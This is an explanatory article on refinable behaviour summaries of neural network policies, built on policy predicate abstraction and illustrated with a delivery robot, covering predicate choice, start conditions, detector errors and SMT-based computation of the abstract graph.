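# Explaining a neural network policy with behaviour summaries that can be refined on demand

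## Background: policies, reachable behaviour and abstraction

A policy is a function that picks one action in each state of its environment. A behaviour summary is a small graph of what a learned policy does over time. Its nodes stand for groups of similar states, and its arrows stand for moves between the groups. A neural network usually computes the policy and is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts the network's weights until the rewards are high. Even a modest network has thousands of weights, and a person can't tell from reading them what the policy will do at the tenth or hundredth step of a run. A full list of the states the policy passes through is usually too long to read, so a summary shortens it by grouping similar states. The summary is refinable on demand if the reader can split a group that is too coarse.

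### States, transitions and a small robot

Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) define the basic terms in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. A state assigns a value to every variable that describes the environment. A transition (s, a, s′) records that action a leads from state s to state s′. The state space consists of all the states, actions and transitions. An action is applicable only in states that satisfy its precondition, and it has no transitions from other states.

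Take a delivery robot in a corridor. Two variables describe it, its position x and its battery charge b, each a whole number from 0 to 5, so there are 36 states. The action Go needs x ≤ 4 and b ≥ 1; it raises x by 1 and lowers b by 1. Charge needs x ≤ 4 and b ≤ 4, and sets b to 5. The robot has arrived when x = 5, and it counts as stranded if b = 0 while x ≤ 4. (The model does allow charging at b = 0, so "stranded" is a label for states that the owner wants the robot to avoid. They are not dead ends.)

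There are 25 possible Go transitions and 25 possible Charge transitions. Suppose the policy charges when b ≤ 1 and goes otherwise. If we keep only the transitions with π(s) = a, where π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, 30 of the 50 remain, one for each state with x ≤ 4. Vinzent and Hoffmann call the result the policy-restricted state space. The policy assigns an action to every state, including those with x = 5, but neither action applies there, so the run ends. Their definition allows a policy to choose an inapplicable action in any state, so a badly trained policy can get stuck, although the robot's policy stops only at its destination.

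The start condition narrows the space further by restricting the states in which the policy may begin. Here it is x = 0 and b ≥ 2, which four states satisfy. The reachable behaviour is everything the policy can produce from these states. For the robot, it fits in a table, with each state written as (x, b).

| Start | States in order | Charges at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b = 2 | (0,2) (1,1) (1,5) (2,4) (3,3) (4,2) (5,1) | x = 1 |
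| b = 3 | (0,3) (1,2) (2,1) (2,5) (3,4) (4,3) (5,2) | x = 2 |
| b = 4 | (0,4) (1,3) (2,2) (3,1) (3,5) (4,4) (5,3) | x = 3 |
| b = 5 | (0,5) (1,4) (2,3) (3,2) (4,1) (4,5) (5,4) | x = 4 |

Every run takes six steps, arrives, and charges exactly once, when b = 1. The four runs share no state, so 28 of the 36 states are reachable, with 24 transitions between them. The eight unreachable states include all five stranded ones.

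The robot's rule is too short to need a summary, but it is a useful example because readers can check any claim about a summary of it against the table. A neural network that computed the same function would produce the same four runs, so anything true of the rule's behaviour is also true of the network's.

### One decision or a course of behaviour

The robot charges in state (1,1) because its battery is at 1. It would still charge at x = 3 with the same battery, but if the battery were raised to 2, it would go. Explanations of this kind identify the features of the current state that affect the choice of action. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) classify them as feature importance in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy that takes images as input, a common form is the saliency map, which highlights the regions that mattered for the decision. One way to make such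 a map is to blur a patch of the input and measure how much the policy's output changes.

The answer about the battery is a correct and complete explanation of that one decision. But we can't work out from it whether the robot ever arrives or how often it charges on the way, because those depend on the policy together with the effects of the actions and the start condition. Suppose a worn-out charger fills the battery only to 2 instead of 5, while the policy stays the same. Every explanation of a single decision, however detailed, also stays the same, since the robot still charges exactly when b ≤ 1. But the run from (0,2) now takes nine steps instead of six, with a stop to charge at every position from 1 to 4.

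In practice, people fill this gap by guessing. Milani and colleagues consider saliency maps insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because an analysis by Atrey and co-authors found that the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. Most claims in the papers Atrey and co-authors reviewed were stories about the agent's behaviour that researchers either made up after looking at a map or already had and then checked with one.

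Explanations of long-term behaviour form a separate and, according to Milani and colleagues, less-studied category. Some pick out informative episodes. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm of Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, for example, looks for states where the best and worst actions differ most in expected reward, and shows the user each such state with what came just before and after it. The user sees real behaviour, but only a sample of it. Others represent the policy as a graph. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) use a Markov chain over groups of states, a graph whose arrows carry the probability of each next group given the current one. They suggest that a person could use it to look for loops or predict where a run will go. Feature importance does not address such questions about the course of behaviour.

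Saulières (2025) makes a similar distinction in a later survey with nearly the same title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. It sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: the policy as a whole, one sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. Behaviour summaries belong in the first category, though strictly they describe the policy and its environment jointly, as the worn-out charger example shows.

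### Predicates, abstract states and over-approximation

The grouping technique is older than neural policies and comes from program verification, which checks whether a program can ever reach a bad state. A program with unbounded variables can have infinitely many states to check. In Graf and Saidi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997), the user supplies a few predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "the battery is at least 2". Concrete states with the same truth values for all the predicates form one abstract state, so m predicates give at most 2^m abstract states, however many concrete states there are.

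Their tool then worked out the arrows using a theorem prover called PVS. For each abstract state and each step of the program, it checked whether a given predicate must hold or must fail afterwards. If PVS could prove neither, the tool kept both possibilities. The resulting graph is an over-approximation, meaning that every real execution of the program has a counterpart in the graph, but the graph may also contain moves that the program cannot make.

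Graf and Saidi tried the method on the alternating bit protocol, a simple scheme for passing messages from a sender to a receiver. They took two predicates from the conditions in the program's steps, and the tool built a graph of five abstract states in 68 seconds. They wanted to prove that the receiver's list of messages always equals the sender's or lags one message behind it, but the graph was too coarse to show this. They then added a predicate about the last message sent. The tool produced the same five-state graph, but a reader could now conclude that the property held in every node. The tool also wrote its graphs in a format that another program could display automatically, so showing them to people, or at least to verification specialists, was an option from the beginning.

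Vinzent and Hoffmann moved the method from programs to neural policies. Their predicates are linear constraints on whole-number variables, for instance x ≤ y. What they abstract is the policy-restricted state space instead of the full one, and they call the result a policy predicate abstraction. It has an arrow for action a from abstract state A to abstract state B exactly when there is some concrete state s in A with π(s) = a from which a leads into B. One such s is enough. (A solver settles each of these questions from the network and the environment model.)

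For the robot, take the single predicate b ≥ 2. It divides the 36 states into a group of 24 with a good battery and a group of 12 with a low one. Three arrows connect them:

- Go, from good to good, for example (0,5) to (1,4)
- Go, from good to low, for example (0,2) to (1,1)
- Charge, from low to good, for example (1,1) to (1,5)

This summary represents 28 reachable states and 24 transitions with two nodes and three arrows, which a person can take in at a glance. It includes all four runs.

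If the graph has no path from a start state to an unsafe state, then the policy has none either, and Vinzent and Hoffmann use this to prove policies safe. The converse does not hold, because a path in the graph may be spurious, meaning that no real run follows it. For example, the two-node graph has a path where the robot charges again and again, which the table rules out. The graph also doesn't show whether the robot can become stranded, because the low-battery group contains both b = 1 and b = 0. Adding the predicate b ≥ 1 would split that group.

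### The 2021 proposal and its status

In 2021, Vinzent and Hoffmann suggested splitting a group because a reader wants to know more. Their paper is about safety verification, and the suggestion takes up one short paragraph at the end of the introduction. They write that their approach could ultimately also serve for interactive visualisation of what a policy does, "and thus a form of explainable AI". Users would see "a small summary of policy behavior" at any one time, namely the policy predicate abstraction, and could "zoom in" using abstraction refinement methods. Vinzent and Hoffmann consider the abstractions "in principle" suited to this and leave exploring the possibility to future work.

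The paragraph does not specify who picks the predicates or how many nodes a person can cope with. The experiments do not settle this either, because they involved no readers and measured only how computing time and the number of abstract states grow on Racetrack, a test problem in which a car has to cross a grid without crashing. A fixed procedure generated the predicates by repeatedly splitting the range of each variable, which is sensible for a scaling test but has little to do with what a reader might want to know.

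In 2021, Vinzent and Hoffmann also had no automatic way to refine the abstraction. They assumed that somebody supplies the predicates and left automatic generation for later, warning that it would be "quite non-trivial", since good predicates should separate regions in which the network behaves differently. Saarland University's publication list includes a 2023 paper by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann on CEGAR, a loop that adds predicates automatically until it proves or refutes a safety property. Predicates chosen for such a proof may not help a person understand the policy, which was not the aim of the verification work.

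The idea appears once more in the abstract of Vinzent's dissertation, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), where Vinzent remarks that the technique "might also turn out to be useful for policy visualization purposes". The dissertation's plans for future work cover faster computation, other kinds of environment and automatic refinement, but not visualisation. Vinzent's publication list runs to 2026, and every title on it contains the word "verification". In the latest entry, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) extend the method to actions with random outcomes and compute bounds on the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state. Their plans for future work are more compact ways to store sets of paths, and continuous variables.

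As of December 2026, nobody else seems to have published a system that shows a reader the policy predicate abstraction of a neural policy and refines it at the reader's request. Saulières's survey, which covers work up to 2024, lists a 2022 paper by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann among nine works that build a graph to "zoom out" a policy, and counts it as one of three that form abstract states from predefined predicates. The literature on explanation therefore includes this kind of abstraction, but not its refinement on demand. The survey classes all nine works as surrogate models, meaning interpretable substitutes for the policy. That label fits a policy predicate abstraction badly, because the abstraction contains everything the policy can do plus possibly some things it cannot, and nobody could run it in the policy's place. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable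 Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, a 2025 paper on testing learned policies, reports no earlier work that joins interpretability, formal verification and falsification (the search for runs that fail). This is weaker evidence of the same gap, because a summary that readers can refine would need only the first two.

Several existing tools partly resemble behaviour summaries that can be refined on demand. *PMC-VIS* (Korn, Méndez and colleagues, 2023) describes an interactive viewer for large decision processes with random outcomes, which displays states along with the probabilities and other quantities that a model checker has computed for them. Its project page at TU Dresden lists an October 2026 paper on integrating explainable formal-methods tools into the viewer, so this line of work is moving towards explanation. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through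 Semantic Clustering* (2024) presents a tool that draws a map of a network's internal features. The user can enlarge a cluster and hover over a point to see the game image behind it. Enlarging a cluster shows its points more clearly but, unlike splitting an abstract state, gives no new guarantee about where the policy can go.

*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020), the work most similar to the proposal, appeared a year earlier. It presents a program that answers questions about a learned system, such as when it moves at low speed, and lets the user type one letter for a less abstract answer and another for a more abstract one. The program covers the relevant inputs with boxes, divides the boxes where necessary, and then looks for predicates that describe them. For its formal question types, the answer may include extra situations but is designed not to leave out any that match, which is again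 over-approximation. Bayani and Mitsch tested it on a controller that balances a two-part pole and on a model of computer processor use, in over 130 interactions with simulated users rather than people. Fanoos therefore already offered refinement on request with formal guarantees. But it analyses only the function from the network's inputs to its outputs, not how the environment responds to actions. For the robot, it could report that charging happens when the battery is low, and define "low" as precisely as the user likes, but not that the robot charges only once on its way down the corridor.

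## Choosing the question, the start states and the terms of description

The two-node summary of the delivery robot depended on choices made before any computing started: what to ask, where runs begin, how the actions work and which predicate to use. Other choices would have produced a different graph of the same policy. The question should be chosen first, because the other choices determine whether the graph contains the answer.

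### What the reader wants to know

The robot's owner might ask whether the robot can ever be stranded. If even one possible run strands it, however unlikely, the answer is yes, so the owner needs a summary that covers every possible run, such as an over-approximation.

Someone who maintains the chargers would rather know where the robot usually charges. It can charge at any position from 1 to 4, one for each start state, so the answer depends on how often each start state occurs. If nine deliveries in ten begin with a full battery, the robot usually charges at x = 4. A graph of possible moves does not show how often each start state occurs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same distinction between formal methods, which cover every permitted case, and probabilistic methods, which estimate or bound how likely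 a violation is.

Questions of the form "why this and not that" are harder to answer from a behaviour summary. For example, a robot that starts with b = 5 stops to charge at x = 4, one step from its destination, and a user might ask why it doesn't go instead. Go is applicable in (4,1) and leads to (5,0), so the robot would have arrived in five steps instead of six. The policy-restricted state space doesn't include this transition, because the policy never takes it. To answer the question, we have to return to the full environment model and try go there.

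Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system that does this. The user proposes an alternative plan, called a foil, and the system simulates it. If the foil fails, the system reports a condition that the failing action required but that wasn't met. If the foil's cost is too high, the system reports the circumstances that made it high. Their main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. Walking left fails because the skull is there, and attacking the skull (an action they added to the game) has a cost of at least 500. They note that the system could switch to the foil if it is as good as the original plan. The robot's owner could argue for switching at x = 4.

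Other systems answer related questions. The system in Hayes and Shah (2017), *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describes a robot's policy in response to general or targeted queries from the people working with it. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, look for formally correct reasons for a whole sequence of a policy's decisions. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that explanations of a single classification usually have one fixed goal, whereas explanations of sequences can have many. Milani and colleagues want designers to state clearly which questions a technique can answer, so that users don't mistake a correlation for a cause.

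### Where runs begin

Safety over many steps is relative to a set of initial states. Suppose the robot may also start at x = 0 with b = 1. It then charges at once, leaves with a full battery and charges again at x = 4. This adds only one state to the 28 reachable ones, because the rest of the run is the same as the run from b = 5. But it is no longer true that every run charges exactly once.

The 2021 study of policy predicate abstraction had a successor in 2022, in which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann considered building the abstract graph with no start condition at all. One graph could then answer any safety question about the policy. They rejected the idea because fixing both the policy and the start condition makes the graph much smaller, and they found this reduction crucial in practice. A new start condition therefore requires a new search, at least from the groups that the old search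 never reached. (The test for a single arrow does not involve the start condition, so a program could keep the answers it already has.)

A start condition is a formula, so a short one can cover many states. In Blocksworld, one of the 2022 test problems, a gripper restacks numbered blocks. The start condition allowed each block to rest only on the table or on a higher-numbered block, and required the number of blocks on the table to be within the safety limit. This left 202 start states with six blocks and 4,139 with eight. In a transport problem with 15 packages, the truck and packages started on the near side of a bridge, which gave over 11.7 million start states. Adding start states doesn't always add much computing time. When Vinzent and Hoffmann raised the number of random start states on Racetrack from 100 to 1,000, the computing time and the number of reachable abstract states grew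 only slightly.

The answer can also differ between start states. In the 2022 study, the search continued after it had reached an unsafe group, because other starts might still be safe. On a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. This is more useful to an owner than "unsafe" because it indicates which starts to avoid or examine. The related work in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) includes MOSAIC, an approach that aims to find regions of start states from which the policy is safe.

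### What the actions do, and how to treat chance

The network only chooses the action. The action's effects come from an environment model, which Marzari and colleagues explain must be either known or a cautious approximation. If the model is wrong, the summary describes behaviour in an environment that differs from the real one. Two sentences were enough to model the robot's environment, but for many real tasks nobody has such a model. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the need for one among the limits of the 2022 method, along with the need for full access to the network.

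If an action's outcome depends on chance, we must also decide whether to include probabilities in the model. Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, so that Go uses a unit of battery without moving the robot. A worst-case model includes both outcomes but not their probabilities. In this model the robot still never becomes stranded, because it goes only when b ≥ 2 and so always has at least 1 unit left. But we can't prove that it arrives, because the model includes a run in which the wheels slip every time. Under a probabilistic model, that run has probability zero and the robot needs about 5.6 Go actions on average to arrive. The worst-case model is enough to answer the owner's question about stranding, but planning a timetable requires the probabilities.

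The two Vinzent studies show the same difficulty. Acceleration sometimes fails in the original Racetrack model, but in 2021 Vinzent and Hoffmann set the probability of failure to zero. The 2022 study allowed actions to fail in Blocksworld and the tile puzzle but not in Racetrack, because a car can always crash if every action fails. With worst-case failures, every policy would have been unsafe, so the answer would have given no information about the network.

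Keeping the probabilities also has a drawback, because one group can contain states with different odds. In the robot's good-battery group, if the wheels don't slip, Go always leads to the low-battery group from b = 2 and never from b = 5, so the most we can say about the whole group is that the probability lies between 0 and 1. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to compute such lower and upper bounds when the policy itself picks actions at random. The method starts from a set of initial states and works forward a fixed number of steps. For networks that issue collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives only an upper bound, the maximum probability of reaching a bad state. The 2026 extension of policy predicate abstraction also computes bounds.

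### Thresholds and relations between variables

Predicates determine what a summary can show a reader, and in both Vinzent studies people had to supply them. In the 2021 study, a predicate compared a weighted sum of variables with a constant. The weights were whole numbers, so the negation of a predicate has the same form. For example, x + b ≥ 6 is false exactly when x + b ≤ 5. The simplest predicates are thresholds on one variable, such as b ≥ 2.

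The robot's policy uses the rule b ≥ 2, so readers can see immediately from the two-node graph when the robot charges, but not whether it will have to charge again before it arrives.

The predicate x + b ≥ 6 does show this. Go raises x by 1 and lowers b by 1, so the sum doesn't change. To finish without charging, the robot must still have b ≥ 2 when it leaves x = 4, which means a sum of at least 6. The predicate therefore separates the part of a run before the last charge from the part after it. Once the sum reaches 6, only Go arrows remain. But the other group now has arrows for both actions, and the summary no longer shows the simple charging rule. The table compares four summaries of the same policy, all with the original start condition and wheels that don't slip.

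| Predicates | Groups reached | Arrows | What a reader can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b ≥ 2 | 2 | 3 | It charges only when the battery is low |
| x + b ≥ 6 | 2 | 4 | It never charges once the sum is 6 or more |
| Both | 4 | 6 | Both of these |
| Both, and x ≥ 1 | 5 | 7 | It also charges at most once |

The third summary still has an arrow from the low-battery group back to the group that will need another charge. Only the states (0,0) and (0,1) produce this arrow, and the robot can't reach them from its permitted start states. The predicate x ≥ 1 separates those two states from the rest and so removes the arrow. If the owner allowed the robot to start in (0,1), the arrow would have to stay because it would represent a possible transition.

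Reproducing the dividing line x + b = 6 with thresholds would take all ten of them, five on x and five on b. The states (1,4) and (1,5), for example, lie on opposite sides of the line, and only the threshold b ≥ 5 separates them. The same argument applies at every step of the line. With all ten thresholds, each of the 36 states is its own group, so the groups no longer summarise anything. One advantage of thresholds is that k of them on one variable give only k + 1 groups instead of 2^k, because the battery can't be at least 4 without also being at least 2.

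The relation is harder to read, though, because people don't usually think in sums of position and charge. It needs a label such as "will arrive without charging again", which fits the relation only under this policy. If the robot charged at b ≤ 2, the right relation would be x + b ≥ 7, so whoever writes the label must already know a good deal about the behaviour. A reader who sees charging only where x + b ≤ 5 may also conclude that the robot compares its battery with the distance left, when it ignores its position. Milani and colleagues warn about this kind of mistaken cause.

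### Halving every range

In the 2021 and 2022 experiments, Vinzent and Hoffmann used only thresholds on single variables, although the method also permits relations between variables. They placed the thresholds by a rule in which the first one on a variable halves its range and later ones keep dividing the pieces. On Racetrack, they began with one threshold for each of the car's two position and two velocity variables, then added more one at a time.

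This rule ignores where the policy's action changes. For the robot's battery, the first cut would be b ≥ 3. The lower group then contains b = 2, where the robot goes, as well as b = 1 and b = 0, where it charges. The threshold that separates these two actions, b ≥ 2, is added later, if at all.

In 2022 the authors adapted the order of refinement to each problem. In Racetrack they refined all the variables together. In the transport problem they first distinguished every position of the truck, then added thresholds for packages and load one by one, because these made verification very hard. In Blocksworld, each block has a cost that rises by one whenever an attempt to move it fails. They refined these cost variables last because they considered them the least important for safety.

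That judgement worked well in the two Blocksworld instances, where the graph took the least computation when it contained every threshold except those on cost. The included thresholds made up 40% of the full set in one instance and 56% in the other. With those thresholds, the program also proved all the abstract start states safe. On Racetrack, by contrast, it proved none safe until it had added every threshold, at which point the graph was no longer an abstraction.

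Leaving out move costs can be a mistake when the graph is meant for a reader. Some of the Blocksworld policies take these costs into account, so they may act differently in two states with the same arrangement of blocks. A graph without costs groups those states together and shows both actions leaving the group, but not why the policy chooses one or the other. It also can't show how much a plan may cost. An automatic search that finds predicates by refinement could also leave costs out if its goal is a safety proof.

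The description also includes the names of the actions. In the tile puzzle, the 2022 policies choose among "left", "right", "up" and "down" instead of every combination of tile and position. They use four actions because training went badly with many, but this also means a reader would see four familiar words on the arrows.

### Policies that read images

Suppose the robot gets a camera picture of its battery gauge instead of the number b. A solver can use a constraint on pixel brightness as a predicate, but no person could understand it. If a simulator produces the pictures, it may still hold the named variables, and predicates can refer to those. A proof would then also need a model of how each state turns into a picture.

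Otherwise somebody has to attach human concepts to the states. Sreedharan and colleagues represent each concept by a classifier, a small learned program that detects whether the concept is present in a state. For two variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they let graduate students play and then asked them which concepts mattered. Six people named 25 concepts for one variant, and seven people named 38 for the other. The researchers wrote scripts to find examples, dropped rare concepts and trained image classifiers for 18 and 32 concepts respectively, with average accuracies of 99.46% and 99.34%. For Montezuma's Revenge, they chose ten concepts per screen themselves and trained classifiers on the game's memory instead of its images.

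The search for a missing condition starts with every concept that is absent from the state where the foil failed. It then samples states where the same action succeeds and removes any concept that is absent from one of them. If no concept remains, the vocabulary lacks the term that would explain the failure, and the system can prompt the user for more concepts. A behaviour summary can also reveal a gap in the vocabulary. If a policy picks one action per state but the summary shows arrows for two actions leaving the same group of states, the policy must distinguish states that the vocabulary doesn't.

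The concepts helped people play. In one experiment, students who failed at a move saw either the missing concept or a saliency map. Those shown the concept finished the puzzle in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those shown the map. Both groups had first learned five concepts and taken a quiz on them, so the result applies to people who already know the terms.

Later work gets its concepts from vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in words. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), each visual predicate is a question to such a model, such as whether a table has no objects on it, so there is no need to train a classifier for every concept. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) goes further and learns true-or-false statements about the world from images, along with the rules by which actions change them. Someone still has to put statements learned this way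 into words.

All these vocabularies describe the policy from outside. In the architecture of *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, the agent makes decisions using only its own internal representations, and the concepts serve as an interface for people. A concept such as "skull on the left" may fit a group of states perfectly without playing any part in the network's decision.

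Designers who can still train the policy may introduce the concepts during training. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to mark the objects that a task mentions, and train the policy to reproduce these marks as a side task while it learns to act. They don't feed the marks to the policy directly, because the marks can be wrong. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* describes a perception module that turns images into structured states for a symbolic policy. Predicates on those states would use the policy's own inputs. But training also adjusts the module to improve performance, so its outputs might drift from what people take the terms to mean.

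### How a detector's mistakes get into the graph

Suppose the robot with a camera has a detector for "battery at least 2" that is wrong in only one of the 28 reachable states, (3,2), where it outputs "low". The robot reaches that state on its run from a full battery and correctly goes on to (4,1). The summary gains an arrow, Go from low to low, and the robot appears to drive on with a low battery. If the detector's only mistake is instead to output "good" in (4,1), the robot appears to charge a good battery. Each arrow looks like a fault in the policy, and a reader searching for faults will notice it first.

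Mistakes can also remove arrows. If the detector outputs "good" whenever b = 1, no reachable state counts as low, and the summary shrinks to one node. A missing arrow proves that the policy never makes that move when the predicates are exact, but with a detector it proves this only for the groups that the detector's outputs define, which may not be the groups the reader has in mind.

High average accuracy does not prevent such damage. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the classifiers were right 99.72% of the time on average, Sreedharan and colleagues found that false negatives sometimes eliminated the true condition, so the search found nothing. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a probability for each concept that accounts for the classifier's measured error rate, and dropped a concept only when its probability fell below 0.01. The search then found the right condition in every test.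 However, its confidence averaged only about 0.50 for three of the four foils, because the concepts involved were so common that seeing them was weak evidence. A summary could likewise assign probabilities to its arrows and mark those that rest on a few doubtful labels.

Vision-language models make more mistakes. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), one classified predicates correctly 86.7% of the time for a Franka robot arm and 98.5% for a two-armed Kuka robot. Each run of the delivery robot passes through seven states, so if errors were independent, a detector with 98.5% accuracy would label about 90% of runs without a mistake, and one with 86.7% accuracy about 37%. In *ViPlan* (2025), most models likewise do well on a single judgement but get worse quickly when a planning task needs many. In *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025), inaccurate classification of states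 reduced a whole robot system's success rate to 0%.

Models recognise some concepts in images more reliably than others. In ViPlan's version of Blocksworld, some models did little better than chance at judging whether a block is "clear", meaning that no other block is on top of it. In its household tasks, "reachable" and "next to" were hard because they leave room for interpretation, while "holding" and "inside" were easier. When summarising behaviour from images, it is therefore safer to start with clearly defined concepts that are visible in a single picture, and to build the others from them by explicit rules.

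A detector may also fail to give an answer. *From Pixels to Predicates* counts "unknown" as false, so a battery would be recorded as low if its gauge were hidden. Graf and Saidi's 1997 tool kept both possibilities when its theorem prover could not decide, and a summary could likewise place an unclear state in both groups. This would add arrows, some of them spurious, but the summary would never lose a real move because a detector answered "unknown", though it still could if the detector gave a confident wrong answer.

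## Computing the summary from the network itself

Once someone has chosen the start condition, the environment model and the predicates, a program can compute the summary from the network's weights, without running the policy.

### When the graph has an arrow

Let P be the chosen set of predicates. For a concrete state s, write s|P for its abstract state, meaning the truth values of all the predicates in s. For an abstract state A, write [A] for the set of concrete states that belong to it. In 2022, Vinzent and Hoffmann, together with Marcel Steinmetz, defined the policy predicate abstraction as the graph that has every abstract state over P as a node and the following set of arrows:

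{ (s|P, a, s′|P) : (s, a, s′) is a transition and π(s) = a }

In other words, we take each transition that the policy makes and replace its two states by their groups. Doing this literally would mean listing all the transitions, so the program tests one possible arrow at a time instead. For an arrow for action a from A to B, it looks for a state s that meets four conditions:

- s belongs to [A]
- a is applicable in s
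- a leads from s to a state in [B]
- π(s) = a

A state that meets all four is a witness for the arrow.

In the 2022 model, an action can have several operators. Each operator has a guard, which is the condition under which it applies, and an update, which gives the new values of the variables. If the robot's wheels can slip, for example, Go has one operator that changes both x and b and another that changes only b. The program tests each operator separately and draws the arrow if any of them has a witness. (In their 2026 extension, Vinzent and colleagues found that keeping the probabilities of the outcomes adds little to the time it takes to compute the graph.)

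### From travelling to stranded

The owner wants to know whether the robot can ever be stranded, which the graph with the single predicate b ≥ 2 could not show. Using the predicates x ≤ 4 and b ≥ 1 instead divides the 36 states into four groups. The robot is "travelling" in the 25 states where both hold, and "stranded" in the five where x ≤ 4 but b = 0. In the other six states, x = 5 and the robot has arrived, with charge left in five and an empty battery in one.

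The policy's graph has no Go arrow from travelling to stranded, although the environment model allows one. If the robot goes in (0,1), it ends up in (1,0) with an empty battery, and the same thing can happen in (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1). But the policy charges in all four states. It goes only when b ≥ 2, which leaves at least one unit, so the arrow has no witness.

This was easy because we know the robot's rule. Nobody has such a rule for a trained network, so the program has to get the same answer from the weights.

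### Turning the network into constraints

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Vinzent and Hoffmann use Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. They write the four conditions as constraints on the variables before the action, such as x and b, and after it, such as x′ and b′.

The networks in these studies consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. This last step is called ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). The final layer has one output for each action, and the policy picks the action with the largest output.

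One hidden neuron is enough for the robot. Let h = max(0, b − 1), and let the network's outputs be h for Go and a constant 0.5 for Charge. If b is 0 or 1, then h = 0 and the network picks Charge. If b is 2 or more, then h is at least 1 and it picks Go. The test for a Go arrow from travelling to stranded now looks like this:

| What must hold | Constraints |
| --- | --- |
| All values are whole numbers in range | 0 ≤ x, b, x′, b′ ≤ 5 |
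| The robot is travelling | x ≤ 4 and b ≥ 1 |
| Go is applicable | x ≤ 4 and b ≥ 1 |
| Go has its usual effect | x′ = x + 1 and b′ = b − 1 |
| The robot is stranded afterwards | x′ ≤ 4 and not b′ ≥ 1 |
| The network picks Go | z = b − 1; h = z if z ≥ 0, otherwise h = 0; h > 0.5 |

Without the last row, x = 0 and b = 1 is a solution. Adding that row leaves no solution, because the other rows force b to be 1, which makes h equal to 0.

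The method is the same for a larger network. Each hidden neuron adds one equation and one if-then-else constraint, and each rival action adds one inequality. Because the inequalities are strict, a state in which two actions tie for the largest output satisfies them for neither action. If that state is the only one that shows a move is possible, the graph will be missing the arrow for that move. The robot's network has no ties on whole numbers, but a tool meant to show every possible move would still need a rule for ties.

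The test is slow because each if-then-else constraint can double the number of cases. The largest networks in the 2022 study have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, so there are 2^128 combinations in principle. A solver can exclude most of them in bulk, but when Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann gave every test directly to Z3, it finished the graph in only a few of their experimental settings.

### Cheaper tests

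The program can often avoid the full test by first trying an easier one that has a solution whenever the full test does. If the easier test has no solution, neither does the full one, so there is no arrow.

The simplest check leaves out the network. If action a can't lead from A to B in the environment, it can't do so under the policy either. Another check uses the network but tests only whether the policy picks a anywhere in A, ignoring where a leads. In the group b ≥ 2 the robot never picks Charge, so this one check rules out every Charge arrow leaving that group. The program can also check the guard first, with or without the network. In the 2022 experiments, the checks on picking and guards helped mainly when there were many predicates. With few predicates, they usually took more time than they saved.

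The most useful simplification was to let the variables take fractional values. This allows the use of Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks with linear constraints, which treats the inputs as real numbers. However, Marabou may find a "state" that doesn't exist. For example, if we write "not b′ ≥ 1" in the robot's test as b′ < 1, then b = 1.8 is a solution, because h is 0.8, the network picks Go and the battery drops to 0.8.

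Branch and bound handles these fractional solutions. Since b has to be a whole number, the program splits the problem into b ≤ 1 and b ≥ 2 and runs Marabou on each part. If b ≤ 1, then h = 0 and the network doesn't pick Go. If b ≥ 2, then b′ is at least 1 and the robot is not stranded. Neither part has a solution, so there is no arrow. In general, the program keeps splitting until it finds a solution in whole numbers, which is a real witness, or runs out of parts. It must stop because every variable has a bounded range.

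For whole numbers, "not b′ ≥ 1" means the same as b′ ≤ 0. Given b′ ≤ 0, Marabou would have found no solution on its first attempt. Vinzent and Hoffmann defined their predicates in 2021 so that every negation has this tighter form.

Marabou's results can also speed up Z3. While running a test, Marabou computes bounds on each neuron's input. If the input can't be positive, the output is 0, and if it can't be negative, the output equals the input. Either way, the neuron's if-then-else constraint becomes a plain equation. This helped noticeably on Racetrack, but branch and bound, which doesn't use Z3 for the network, was faster still.

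### Searching forward from the start states

The program starts with the groups that contain at least one permitted start state and finds their outgoing arrows. It then does the same for each new group the arrows lead to, until no new ones turn up. This avoids testing all pairs of groups.

For a given group and action, any combination of truth values could be the destination, so m predicates give up to 2^m candidates. To reduce this number, the program checks whether the source group and the action already determine each predicate's value afterwards. It also works out in advance which predicates imply others, as thresholds on the same variable do. It then tests each remaining combination, first without the network, then with Marabou, and finally exactly.

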